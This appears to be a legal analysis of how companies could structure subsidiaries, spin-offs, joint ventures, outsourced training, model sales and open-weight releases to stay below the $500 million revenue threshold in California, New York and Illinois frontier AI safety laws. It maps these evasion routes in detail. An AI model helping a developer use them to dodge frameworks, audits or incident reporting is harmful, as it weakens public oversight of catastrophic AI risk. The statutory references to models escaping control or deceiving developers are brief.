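# Corporate structuring to escape size-based AI safety obligations

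## What the size tests in frontier AI laws decide

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a safety law for the most powerful AI models, and all three impose their heaviest duties only on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Corporate structuring to escape those duties means arranging a business so that the model's developer falls below that threshold. A company could move development into a subsidiary, spin it off, share it through a joint venture, or pay an outside firm to train the model. A small company could also publish a model's trained parameters, known as an open-weight release, so that larger firms can run and modify a model they did not develop. Employers, taxpayers and banks have a similar incentive wherever a legal duty begins at a certain size.

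How much AI developers stand to gain from restructuring depends on what the three laws require only of large developers. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), from the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, describes the three acts together as a de facto national standard, because developers of advanced models will deploy them in those states as well as everywhere else. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* goes further and treats any developer whose models are accessible to users in one of the three states as within the laws' reach.

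### The two-step test

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) on 29 September 2025. New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) in 2025, and the state rewrote it in March 2026 to follow California's model. Illinois followed in early July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed Senate Bill 315. The three laws define who is covered in nearly the same way, and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) calls the thresholds "materially identical".

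The first step is to determine whether a model is a frontier model, meaning a general-purpose AI model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material change that the developer makes to an earlier model. A person or company that has trained or started training such a model is a frontier developer, regardless of revenue. Crowell & Moring report that only a handful of models exceed the threshold so far, and that analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

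In the second step, a frontier developer counts as a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year. An affiliate is any person that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or shares a controller with it, directly or through intermediaries. For example, a laboratory that trains a frontier model and has $50 million in sales is only a frontier developer on its own, but it is a large frontier developer if a parent company with $600 million in sales controls it. The acts do not define "control."

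Revenue here means sales, not profit or money raised from investors, so a laboratory with billions of dollars of venture capital and almost no customers stays in the lower tier. A developer's status depends on its revenue in the previous year, so revenue in 2026 determines status in 2027. A company that has never trained a frontier model, or started to, is outside these laws however large its sales.

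### Duties, dates and penalties

Most of the duties concern "catastrophic risk", which the acts define as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or escaping the control of its developer or user.

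A large developer must publish a frontier AI framework that explains how it manages that risk. The framework must cover, among other things, the capability levels at which the developer considers a model dangerous, the safeguards it then applies, its use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased model parameters, and the risks of using models inside the company. The developer must also follow the framework, review it every year, and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

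The table shows who has which obligations. It draws on the texts of SB 53 as chaptered, which GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025) reproduces in full; the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended; and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

| Duty | Who owes it | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic transparency report with each new frontier model | Every frontier developer | Since 1 January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 | From 1 January 2027 |
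| Reports of critical safety incidents (24 hours if lives are in imminent danger) | Every frontier developer | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| No materially false statements about catastrophic risk | Every frontier developer | Since 1 January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 | From 1 January 2027 |
| No retaliation against safety staff who report dangers | Every frontier developer | Since 1 January 2026 | None in the act | From 1 January 2027 |
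| Frontier AI framework | Large only | Since 1 January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 | From 1 January 2028 |
| Risk-assessment summaries in the transparency report | Large only | Since 1 January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 | From 1 January 2027 |
| Summaries to the state of risks from internal use, normally every three months | Large only | Since 1 January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 | From 1 January 2027 |
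| Anonymous internal channel for staff concerns | Large only | Since 1 January 2026 | None in the act | From 1 January 2027 |
| Disclosure statement, and a share of the state's running costs | Large only | None | From 1 January 2027, renewed every two years | From 1 January 2027, renewed yearly |
| Independent compliance audit | Large only | None | None | Yearly from 1 January 2028 |
| Maximum civil penalty | Large only | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

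Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) gives 1 January 2027 as the day the Illinois act takes effect. The legislature set a later start only for the framework and the audit, so large developers must provide summaries of their risk assessments for a year before they must have the framework under which they are supposed to conduct those assessments. A developer with a California framework will presumably use that one.

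Even the smallest frontier developer must provide a basic transparency report. It lists the developer's website and contact details, along with the model's release date, languages, supported forms of output, intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. A developer could fill in the report from an ordinary product page, and no item in it concerns danger. The shared duty to report incidents is more substantial. It covers theft of or tampering with a model's parameters that leads to death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk that has been realized, loss of control over a model that causes death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer outside a test in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk.

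In New York, California and Illinois, the civil penalties apply only to large developers. *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, from Morrison Foerster, confirms that New York's amending bill became law. The bill's penalty clause applies only to "a large frontier developer" for every breach it lists: failing to publish or send a required document, making a forbidden false statement, failing to report an incident, and departing from its own framework. The California and Illinois acts limit their penalties in the same way. This is strange for incident reports and false statements, because those duties bind every frontier developer. A small developer that conceals a critical safety incident breaks the law in all three states but faces no civil penalty under any of the acts. Neither Morrison Foerster nor Latham & Watkins mentions this limit when listing the penalties, though it may matter as much as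 any line in the table to a company deciding which side of $500 million to be on.

New York and Illinois add a charge of $1,000 for each day a disclosure statement is missing or false. The clause covers "any person" who develops, deploys or operates a "large frontier model", a phrase neither legislature defined. But only large frontier developers have to file the statement, so the charge presumably applies only to them.

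Small developers can still face some enforcement. In California, an employee responsible for handling the risk of critical safety incidents can sue a frontier developer of any size for retaliation, and the court may order the developer to stop and to pay the employee's legal fees. All three acts also leave other laws in place, so an attorney general might try to apply general fraud or consumer-protection rules to a small developer that lied about its model.

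### How the revenue figure arose

California's first attempt at such a law had no revenue test. SB 1047, which Senator Scott Wiener wrote in 2024, would have applied to models trained with 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million, but Newsom vetoed it. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, at first used only a compute test. The version of 8 July 2025 defined a "large developer" as anyone who had trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, and from 2027 the attorney general was to revise that definition by regulation.

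A revenue test followed a week later. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 16 July, records that Wiener agreed to add a second condition of $100 million in annual gross revenue. The committee wanted to avoid overburdening smaller startups, and it took the figure from a transparency proposal that the AI company Anthropic had published nine days earlier. It presented the change as a response to experts whom Newsom had convened after his veto. They had concluded that training compute works best, if at all, as an easy first filter for developers that may deserve closer scrutiny. The response is only half convincing, because the experts doubted whether compute picks out the right models, and a company's sales are no better a guide to that.

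By September the revenue threshold was $500 million. In a second analysis under the same title, for a hearing on 11 September, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed the increase among several changes made "to address opposition concerns". Wiener had also dropped a requirement for independent audits from 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and replaced the attorney general's power over the definition with yearly advice from the state's Department of Technology. Two industry groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, still opposed the bill, while Anthropic supported it. The September text also strengthened the bill in one respect, by creating the lower tier, which applied the basic report, the incident reports and the whistleblower protections to every developer past the compute threshold. Under the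 July amendments, a developer with less than $100 million in revenue would have owed nothing, because every duty fell on "large developers".

New York's RAISE Act, as first passed, applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power to train frontier models. The March 2026 amendment replaced that test with California's $500 million revenue test, so the act no longer covers a laboratory that spends heavily on training but sells little. The amendment also removed a clause on models distilled from larger ones and, according to Morrison Foerster, reduced the maximum penalties from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million. Illinois then adopted the $500 million threshold and restored the independent audit that California had dropped.

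The number came from a company's policy proposal, and the legislature multiplied it by five in response to critics of the bill. The committee's analyses do not tie either figure to a level of sales at which a developer's models become more dangerous.

### Whether small developers should be exempt

The argument for exempting smaller companies is that compliance burdens them most. Writing a framework, keeping it current and preparing quarterly summaries for a state agency takes a certain number of skilled people whether a company earns $50 million or $50 billion. Audits could add to the disparity. Latham & Watkins expect qualified auditors to be scarce at first, because financial auditors may lack expertise in AI safety, while safety researchers may lack audit experience or the independence that Illinois requires. The California legislature said in its findings that it wished to follow the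 frontier of AI research "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier".

That phrase describes companies that are both small and behind the frontier, and the compute threshold already exempts them. The revenue test adds an exemption for small companies at the frontier, which are not typical startups. SB 1047 had paired the same threshold of 10^26 operations with a training cost of $100 million, which gives a rough idea of the money involved. A developer that can pay for such a run can generally pay someone to write down how it will manage the risks.

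The main objection to a revenue test is that a model's danger doesn't depend on its maker's revenue. A model that can give expert help with a biological weapon gives the same help whether its maker sold $5 million or $5 billion of services last year, and the statutory definition of catastrophic risk doesn't mention revenue. Newsom made a similar point in his SB 1047 veto message, which both committee analyses quote. He warned that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public false security, since smaller, specialised models might prove "equally or even more dangerous". A year later he signed a bill that demands much less but keeps the same compute threshold and adds a revenue test. The legislature also found, in the bill text on GovBuddy, that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, "may pose significant catastrophic risk" one day,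 and that new legislation may then be necessary.

How much the exemption reduces safety depends on how many developers exceed the compute threshold but not the sales threshold. If nearly every model past 10^26 operations comes from a company with sales far above $500 million, the exemption does little harm or good because it spares almost nobody. The exemption matters more as training gets cheaper and the number of models past the compute threshold climbs towards the 200 that analysts project for 2030. Some of those models will probably come from companies with modest sales, and others could come from companies deliberately kept small.

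By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must advise the legislature on whether to update the law's definitions so that "large frontier developer" covers developers that are "well-resourced". That term is broader than revenue and could include a laboratory with little revenue but a lot of investors' money. The department must also favour tests that a developer can apply before it starts training and that outsiders can verify. Its advice is not binding, and the $500 million revenue threshold remains until the legislature votes to change it.

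### What a company saves below the line

In December 2026, only California's law, SB 53, is in force. A frontier developer that stays out of its large category does not have to publish or follow a framework, publish summaries of its risk assessments, report to the state on internal use, or run an anonymous reporting channel for staff. It also avoids all of the act's civil penalties. The major developers were already publishing frameworks voluntarily, as the California legislature found, so staying out would spare the best-known companies little paperwork. The difference for them is legal, because a large developer that departs from its published framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. A frontier developer outside the large category can rewrite or abandon its framework without breaking SB 53, so long as it does not mislead anyone about how it manages catastrophic risk.

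Even so, $1 million is 0.2 per cent of the revenue of a company that has just reached the threshold. Avoiding one such penalty would hardly cover the cost of reorganising a business, although penalties for repeated violations can add up and bad publicity may cost more than the fine.

From 1 January 2027, a company that is not classed as a large developer will also avoid filing disclosure statements in New York and Illinois. In these statements, privately held developers must name everyone who owns 5 per cent or more, or has done so in the past five years. Both states also require a new statement whenever ownership of a frontier model changes. Large developers share the costs of running the two programmes, so when one leaves the category, the others must cover its share.

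The Illinois audit is likely to be the biggest of these duties. The auditor may see all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of everything the developer has published under the act, and must assess the developer's internal controls in detail. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report. No other duty in the three laws lets an outsider check a developer's account of itself, so a developer with something to hide, or just a strong preference for secrecy, would have the most reason to avoid this one. A company that first becomes large after the start of 2028 gets 90 days before the audit duty applies. For all other companies, revenue in calendar year 2027 determines whether they must hire an auditor in January 2028.

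## Subsidiaries, spin-offs and joint ventures under the statutes

Because affiliates' revenue counts towards the $500 million threshold, a parent that wants to keep frontier training outside the large category has to leave it to a company it does not control. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), an affiliate is a person "controlling, controlled by, or under common control with" the developer. The New York State Senate's *Section 1420 Definitions* (2026) and the Illinois act use the same phrase.

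Once control exists, the acts count all of an affiliate's revenue, from any line of business, regardless of the size of the stake. If a supermarket chain controls a laboratory through a 51 per cent holding, all of its grocery sales count towards the laboratory's total. Indirect control also counts, so placing holding companies or a foreign subsidiary in between makes no difference. The acts leave open whether sales between affiliates count twice, which could matter to a group with revenue close to $500 million.

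### What control means

A shareholder with more than half the votes can elect the board and so controls the company. But American law has long treated a majority of votes as sufficient for control but not necessary, according to Laster's *How to Evaluate Non Majority Control Part One* (2025). A person with fewer votes may have a right to appoint most of the directors, or a contract that lets them decide how the company is run. A minority block can also win board elections when thousands of small shareholders hold the rest and few of them vote.

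The AI acts don't say which of these count, so a court would probably look at how related statutes use the same terms. SB 53's definition of an affiliate is nearly identical to the one in California's corporate code, reproduced in LegalFix's *CA Corp Code § 150* (2019). That code defines control as the power to direct a corporation's management and policies, according to FindLaw's *California Code, Corporations Code*, and it uses a test of more than 50 per cent of the votes only for three named sections. SB 53 has no majority test, although California's legislature evidently knew how to write one.

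New York's closest equivalent is a takeover rule, the New York State Senate's *Section 912 Requirements relating to certain business combinations* (2014). It also defines control as the power to direct management and policies, "whether through the ownership of voting stock, by contract, or otherwise", and adds a presumption that anyone who owns 10 per cent of a corporation's voting stock controls it.

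The broadest survey of such definitions is *How to Evaluate Non-Majority Control* (Laster, 2026), by J. Travis Laster, a judge on Delaware's Court of Chancery. He examined American statutes on securities, banking, insurance, utilities, foreign investment and takeovers, and found that all of them take what he calls a functional approach. Under this approach, control is a question of fact about who has actual power, and a court adds up the sources of influence: votes, senior posts, past dealings between the two companies, and contracts. State securities laws generally follow the federal ones in this. The approach dates back to at least 1912, when the US Supreme Court found that the Union Pacific railroad controlled another company with 37.5 per cent of its stock, later 46 per cent, partly because Union Pacific's president had also become president of the other company. In two cases in the 1930s,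 the court refused to hold that control always requires at least a third of the votes.

Laster is arguing one side of an ongoing dispute. Delaware recently amended its corporate code to define a controlling stockholder in more formal terms, and his article attacks the account of legal history that helped bring about the amendment. Most of the statutes he surveyed also define control expressly, which the AI acts do not. A company that wanted a narrow reading would surely cite the Delaware amendment. But the amendment belongs to another state's corporate code, and Laster finds that one purpose of the functional definitions is to reach the people who really exercise power instead of figureheads. That purpose fits a parent and its captive AI developer rather well.

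The choice of definition matters most for stakes of half or less. The table applies several definitions to stakes of 15, 40 and 50 per cent, assuming the holder has no other source of influence. They include one from a California financial statute (Public.Law, *Financial Code section 31038*) and a New York one for investment companies (Public.Law, *N.Y. Banking Law Section 519*).

| Definition | Test | 15% of votes | 40% of votes | 50% of votes |
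|---|---|---|---|---|
| California Corporations Code, general rule | Power to direct management and policies | Depends on the facts | Depends on the facts | Depends on the facts |
| California Corporations Code, three named sections | More than 50% of votes | No control | No control | No control |
| California Financial Code, section 31038 | 35% of votes, or power to direct; presumption from 20% | Depends on the facts | Control | Control |
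| New York Business Corporation Law, section 912, and Banking Law, section 519 | Power to direct; presumption from 10% | Presumption of control | Presumption of control | Presumption of control |

None of these definitions binds a court interpreting an AI act, and section 912 expressly applies only to its own subject. Courts must construe SB 53 liberally to achieve its purposes, which favours the state in a close case. But the act gives no agency the power to define control, and "affiliate" is not among the definitions that California's Department of Technology must review each year.

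New York can settle this more easily. Senate bill *S. 8828*, which amended the RAISE Act, lets a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services adopt rules to implement the act, and those rules could define control. The department already works with the 10 per cent presumption in banking, and under the same banking section its superintendent may decide, on application, whether a particular holding amounts to control. The RAISE Act has no such procedure, though the office could presumably create one.

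Lawyers expect the department to be an active regulator. In Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*, Michael Borgia of Davis Wright Tremaine calls the department "one of the most ambitious and aggressive technology regulators in the country". Vivek Mohan of Gibson Dunn expects it to enforce clear filing and fee duties vigorously but finds it unclear what it will do with vaguer standards. Control is a very vague standard, so it is also unclear how the department will enforce it.

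### One parent, five structures

Suppose a parent company with $40 billion in revenue last year wants a new frontier model, and another company, with $50 million in sales of its own, trains it. Suppose also that the parent did not "initiate" the training, since doing so would make the parent a frontier developer in its own right.

If the developer is a wholly owned subsidiary, the parent's $40 billion counts in full, so the developer is large. The parent holds every vote and therefore controls the subsidiary under any definition of control. Using a subsidiary can still change who owes the duties, because the acts place them on the developer and not on its affiliates. The subsidiary writes the framework, and the attorney general would sue the subsidiary for a penalty. California's ban on retaliation also binds the frontier developer, so a parent that employed the safety staff itself might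 argue that the ban did not apply to it. To make that argument, the parent would have to explain how it managed the model's risks without having initiated its training.

A spin-off is a better way to avoid the obligations. The parent gives its shares in the developer to its own shareholders, so the same people initially own both companies. This common ownership does not by itself amount to common control, because thousands of separate shareholders do not direct the companies together. If the separation is real, only the developer's $50 million counts toward the size threshold.

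The outcome for a spin-off depends on whether any one person can still direct both companies. A founder with most of the votes in the parent will normally receive most of the votes in the spun-off company too. Because an individual can be an affiliate, the two companies are then under common control and the $40 billion is included again. Without such a founder, a court would look for remaining ties: a block of shares that the parent kept, a shared chief executive, or a contract that gives the parent the final say over budgets or research. The Union Pacific case suggests that a court would give a shared chief executive considerable weight when there is also a large shareholding.

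New York's 10 per cent presumption would produce odd results in a spin-off. A fund manager with 10 per cent of each company would be presumed to control both, which would put the companies under common control. Section 912 has an exception for banks, brokers, trustees and similar holders who hold shares in good faith for owners who lack control. The AI acts have no such exception, so a regulator that adopted the presumption would probably have to adopt the exception too.

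In a 50/50 joint venture, the parent and an independent partner each hold half the votes and appoint half the board, so the parent can block any decision but cannot make one alone. The venture would argue that control means the power to direct, which neither partner has, so only the venture's own revenue counts. The state would answer that two partners who run a company by agreement both control it. Each partner would exceed the 35 per cent threshold for control in California's financial statute, and New York's presumption would apply to both. I think the state has the better argument if the parent also has a casting vote, picks the chief executive or supplies most of the money and staff. If the partners really are equal, the result is uncertain in California, but New York and Illinois have wording that may cover this case.

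Which company trains the model matters here too. Suppose the partner, a start-up with $20 million in sales, trains the model itself and leaves only the selling to the joint venture. The start-up is then the developer. The parent may control the joint venture, but it does not control the start-up, and no third person controls both the parent and the start-up. The start-up would have to add the venture's revenue to its own if it controls the venture, but not the parent's $40 billion.

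The hardest case is a parent that holds 40 per cent of a developer, has veto rights, and supplies the developer's computing power under a contract. Forty per cent lies between the two holdings in the Union Pacific case, and California's financial statute would automatically treat it as control. Under a functional test, the answer depends first on who owns the other 60 per cent. If small shareholders do, the parent will normally win board elections, and its revenue probably counts. If one founder does, the founder elects the board, and the state has to rely on the vetoes and the contract to show that the parent has control.

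A veto over selling the company or issuing new shares protects an investment, while a veto over the annual budget, the choice of chief executive or the training plan gives the parent a part in management, although it can only block decisions. Under California's financial statute, "a commercial contract for goods or nonmanagement services" does not count as a means of control, and renting out computers would usually fall within that exclusion. SB 53 has no such exclusion, so the state could count the computing contract together with the votes and vetoes. The contract would carry more weight if the parent were the only supplier and could refuse capacity for a training run it disliked.

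If the parent has a 15 per cent stake and nothing else, its revenue probably does not count. Laster relies on Adolf Berle and Gardiner Means's 1932 book on corporate ownership, which estimated that a shareholder would need at least about 15 per cent for control without management's support. Laster considers 20 per cent a reasonable point for a presumption of control. New York's takeover and banking rules would already presume control at 15 per cent, but the parent could try to rebut the presumption by showing that it has no say in how the developer works. The outcome depends on what comes with the shares. Federal banking rules presume control at a lower share of the votes when the holder also has other sources of influence, and a 15 per cent holder with board seats and an exclusive computing contract would look quite different from a passive one.

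### New companies and last year's revenue

The test uses the previous year's revenue, so a new independent company starts outside the large category, however fast it grows. The acts also have no rule for annualizing revenue from part of a year. Suppose a company starts selling in July 2027 and brings in $80 million a month. Its 2027 revenue of $480 million keeps it out of the category for all of 2028, even though it brings in $960 million that year. It becomes large on 1 January 2029, eighteen months after its first sale. Under the Illinois General Assembly's act, the audit duty would begin 90 days later.

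A test of past revenue lets a developer work out its status for the whole year on 1 January, before it decides whether to start a training run. If the test used current revenue, the developer's duties could change in the middle of a run. But under a past-revenue test, a model can be on sale for a year or more before its developer must have a framework, and frontier models become outdated quickly.

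On the most natural reading of the acts, a large company's new subsidiary counts as large from the day it is formed. The acts define an affiliate in the present tense, as a person "controlling" the developer, and the size test uses the previous year's revenue of the developer and its affiliates. If a parent with $40 billion in revenue last year sets up a subsidiary in March, the subsidiary is large immediately. Under the same reading, a spun-off company leaves the category on the day of the separation, because its former parent is no longer an affiliate. A state could argue instead that the test should use the affiliates the developer had last year, which would keep a spun-off company in the category until the end of the following calendar year. Applied on its own, though, that reading would let a new subsidiary escape, because it had no affiliates before it existed.

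The legal form of a spin-off also matters. If the parent spins off an existing subsidiary with $700 million in sales, the subsidiary remains large because it earned that revenue itself. If the parent first moves the same business into a new corporation, the new corporation has no prior-year revenue in its own name. The acts' revenue test does not mention predecessors. New York's RAISE Act does mention them in its ownership disclosure clause, so their omission from the revenue test helps a company that wants its revenue counted from zero. SB 53's instruction to construe the act liberally might still lead a California court to count the old sales.

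A parent company could not keep escaping the obligations by setting up a new company for each model and retaining control, because all of these companies would be its affiliates. It would have to find new, independent owners each time and hand them its most valuable product.

### Partners acting in concert

New York and Illinois define "person" to cover individuals, companies, partnerships, joint ventures and any "group of persons acting in concert". That phrase does not appear in California's SB 53, which uses "person" throughout without defining it.

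The definition could make a group either the frontier developer or its affiliate. Two companies that plan, pay for and carry out a training run together may be one person that trained the model, even if they never set up a company for it. Two equal partners in a joint venture might each lack control but have it together. If they are one person, that person controls the developer and is its affiliate, so the $40 billion counts in New York and Illinois even if the parent could never outvote its partner.

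A weakness of that second argument is that the acts do not specify how to measure a group's revenue, so a company could object that the group itself has none. The obvious answer is to add up the members' revenues, and otherwise the wording would have little effect in the revenue test.

It is harder to say when independent companies act in concert. Section 912 is a possible guide. For takeovers, it attributes shares to anyone who has an agreement or understanding, written or unwritten, with the owner about buying, holding, voting or disposing of them. By analogy, partners who agree how to vote their shares in a developer act in concert. A customer and a supplier who each pursue their own interests under a contract do not, because otherwise almost every business would count as one person with its suppliers. The phrase also comes at the end of a list of organisations, which suggests a group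 that works like an organisation. The partners in a real joint venture therefore probably count as one person, but a parent and a start-up that trains a model on its own and sells the parent access probably do not.

### Investors as affiliates

The law firm Steptoe writes in a summary of SB 53 that a developer's affiliates "potentially" include major investors, but gives no reasons. If Steptoe means that an investor's size or the amount it has invested makes it an affiliate, the act does not support this. An investor can spend billions of dollars on nonvoting shares and have no power over the company. The summary also describes the revenue test as covering the preceding fiscal year, but the act uses the calendar year.

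The suggestion is right about investors who have control as well as a financial stake, such as the 40 per cent holder when small shareholders own the rest. It also implies that when an investment firm controls a developer, the revenue of every other company the firm controls counts towards the developer's total, because all of them are under common control. A laboratory with $10 million in sales could be a large frontier developer because its majority owner also controls an airline.

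The New York and Illinois definitions are harder to apply to groups of investors. Start-up investors commonly sign an agreement on how they will vote for directors, and the state could call the signatories a group acting in concert and add up all their revenues. This would catch a parent that had split one controlling stake among several friendly holders. It could also make an ordinary start-up count as a large developer because one of its dozen small investors is a big corporation. A court would probably want evidence that the investors used the agreement to run the company and not only to share out board seats.

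Government-owned investors may not count as affiliates. The list defining "person" in the New York and Illinois statutes ends with "any other nongovernmental organization", which implies that everything before it is nongovernmental too. A state investment fund that controlled a developer could argue that it is not a person, and so not an affiliate, whatever its revenue.

### What New York's ownership filings reveal

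New York's disclosure statements will contain some of the facts needed to decide these cases. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1428 Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), privately held developers must list past and current holders of 5 per cent or more, so the lists could show that a former parent had recently sold its stake. If the developer or its parent is publicly traded, the statement has to name only holders of 50 per cent or more, so a 40 per cent stake in a listed developer would not appear.

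The required list covers only ownership, not veto rights, rights to appoint directors or computing contracts, which matter most when a stake is below half. The office may, however, ask for further information on its form. A parent that is itself a large frontier developer has to list its own owners, but not the AI companies in which it holds shares.

A larger gap is that only companies already in the large category have to file. If lawyers for the developer in the earlier example, with $50 million in sales, conclude that its 40 per cent holder does not control it, the company counts itself as small and files nothing. The office then never sees the stake that would have given it a reason to question that conclusion.

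Every frontier developer has to publish a transparency report with a new model, and the office has to publish a list of the large developers that have filed. A developer that has published a report but is not on the list has presumably classed itself as small. Outsiders can therefore identify companies for the office to ask about, but these companies do not have to publish their revenue or name their affiliates. The office could try to use its rulemaking power to require a short statement of both from every frontier developer, though a company might object that the legislature deliberately limited ownership disclosure to large developers.

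## Outsourced training, model transfers and open-weight releases under the statutes

A large company can also get a frontier model from a developer it neither owns nor controls. It can pay for the training, buy the finished model, or build on parameters that a small company has published. The affiliate rule doesn't cover these arrangements, so the large company owes duties only if it is a frontier developer itself. Whether it is one depends mostly on whose computing power counts under the acts.

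### Paying a laboratory to train a model

*California SB 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as a person who "has trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model" and who has "used", or intends to use, enough computing power to pass 10^26 operations. New York's definition is identical. If a retailer with $40 billion in sales pays an independent laboratory with $50 million in sales to train such a model, the laboratory is a frontier developer, but not a large one. The retailer is a large frontier developer, and owes every duty in the acts, if it initiated the training and used the computing power. Otherwise, nobody has to write a safety framework for the model.

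None of the three acts defines "initiate", but a client that decides whether and when a training run happens has probably initiated it. In ordinary English, a company that orders a model and pays for it has initiated its training, much as a client initiates the construction of a building. The retailer's lawyers would answer that the word is there for unfinished runs. Because the definition puts "initiated" beside "intends to use", it may only extend the duties to a developer that has started a run and not yet passed the threshold. That argument is reasonable, but the word can also cover a client that orders a run, and courts must construe SB 53 liberally.

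The word "used" gives the retailer a better defence. If the laboratory rents the chips, writes the code and runs the job, the laboratory has used the computing power and the retailer has only paid for it. The defence is weaker if the retailer signs the cloud contract itself or lends the laboratory its own data centre. The Illinois act omits this condition and covers anyone who "trains, or initiates the training of, a frontier model using computing power" above the threshold, so a client that initiates a big enough run is arguably covered whoever operates the machines. In New York and Illinois, the state could also argue that the client and the laboratory are a group acting in concert, and therefore one person.

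Whether a company that outsources training falls under the statutes' definitions would depend largely on the contract. A retailer that specifies the model, sets the date of the run, supplies the chips and takes the only copy would struggle to avoid any of the definitions. A retailer that pays in advance for two years' access to whatever the laboratory trains next is just a customer. Other contracts fall between these two, with the client covering most of the cost in return for exclusive use but leaving the design to the laboratory. A careful client could probably stay outside California's definition with such a contract, but it would run a real risk of falling under Illinois's.

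The laboratory also has to keep its annual revenue, including its fees, from exceeding $500 million, or it becomes a large developer the following year. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) puts the cost of a run of 10^26 operations at around $100 million. A laboratory with $50 million of other sales could therefore complete four such contracts a year at cost, but a fifth would take it over the limit. The client could reduce the fees by supplying chips instead of cash, but then it would look much more like a user of the computing power.

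Neil Chilson, a technology-policy lawyer, objected while SB 53 was still a bill that size exemptions can favour large buyers who outsource regulated work to smaller, exempt firms (*More on SB 53*, in the newsletter Out of Control). An exempt laboratory doesn't have to pay for a framework or an audit, so it can charge less than a large developer for the same model. Work then moves to the exempt firm, although this makes the model no safer.

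Chilson applies the point to companies outside the AI industry. He cites a count of about 9,100 American companies with sales above $500 million in 2024, including banks, hospital systems and retailers. Any of them would become a large frontier developer by training one frontier model, but could avoid this by licensing a model and customising it. He concedes that nearly all of them would license anyway, because training a frontier model is expensive and difficult. The law therefore changes few of these decisions. If a bank licenses its model from a large developer, the important duties still apply, because the supplier has to maintain a framework for that model. They disappear only when the supplier is small, a distinction Chilson doesn't draw. He expects California to regulate large users too if licensing becomes the usual practice.

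### Selling a finished model

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) originally let a developer transfer its duties by selling all intellectual property rights in a frontier model, including the right to resell it. The buyer became "the large developer", even if it had never trained a model. A seller that kept any of the rights stayed responsible. One company was therefore always responsible for the model, but a seller could have transferred it to a shell company with no staff or money.

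*An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026) repealed the whole article and replaced it with one that has no such rule. California and Illinois have none either. A company becomes a frontier developer by training a model or initiating its training, not by buying a finished one. If the retailer buys the laboratory's model outright, it can sell access to millions of people without owing any of the duties.

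The laboratory remains a frontier developer because it has trained a frontier model. The acts define deploying as making a model available to a third party for use, modification or copying, so the sale counts as deployment and the laboratory must publish the basic transparency report when it sells. After the sale, no company has to assess the catastrophic risks of what the retailer does with the model. It is also unclear whether the laboratory must report incidents, because that duty covers "its frontier models" and the model now belongs to someone else.

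This route is of no use to a company that already trains frontier models. Any frontier developer that deploys a new frontier model must publish a transparency report on it, and the acts don't require that the developer trained the model itself. A large developer's framework must apply to "the large frontier developer's frontier models", which would naturally include purchased ones. A buyer that promises to buy the model before the training run begins may also have initiated the training, because the sale then looks like a commission.

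A very high sale price could make the laboratory a large developer, but only after it had sold the model. If it sells the model for $2 billion in 2027, the money probably counts as gross revenue, although the laboratory could argue that it sold an asset and did not earn ordinary income. It would then enter the large category in 2028. Regulators in New York and Illinois might not learn of the sale, because only large developers have to renew a disclosure statement when a model's ownership changes.

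### Building on published parameters

An open-weight release can serve many large companies at once. Suppose a company with $20 million in sales trains a model with 1.2 × 10^26 operations and publishes its parameters. Publication is a form of deployment, so the company must publish the basic transparency report. It also has a small developer's other duties on incidents, false statements and, outside New York, retaliation. It doesn't have to assess what the model can do before releasing it, which matters more for an open-weight model because the company cannot take the parameters back.

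An open release also narrows the duty to report incidents. Access to the parameters is hardly unauthorised when anyone may download them, so it is no longer a reportable incident. Harm from copies run on other people's computers still counts if it results from a catastrophic risk, but the publisher may never learn of it.

The acts are unclear about copies that others have changed. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), Governor Kathy Hochul's memorandum on signing New York's original act addressed incidents involving a model "modified by an unaffiliated third party". The developer's report could describe the limits of its knowledge, which implies that the original developer still has to report. The amended act has no such sentence. Chilson asked California to specify that the original developer need not publish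 a new transparency report when a stranger modifies its model, but the legislature passed SB 53 without that clarification. However, the duty arises on "deploying" a substantially modified version, so the original developer presumably does not have to publish a report for a version that someone else deploys.

Whether the companies that modify the model become frontier developers depends on one sentence that is nearly identical in all three acts. The count of computing power "shall include computing for the original training run" and for later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model".

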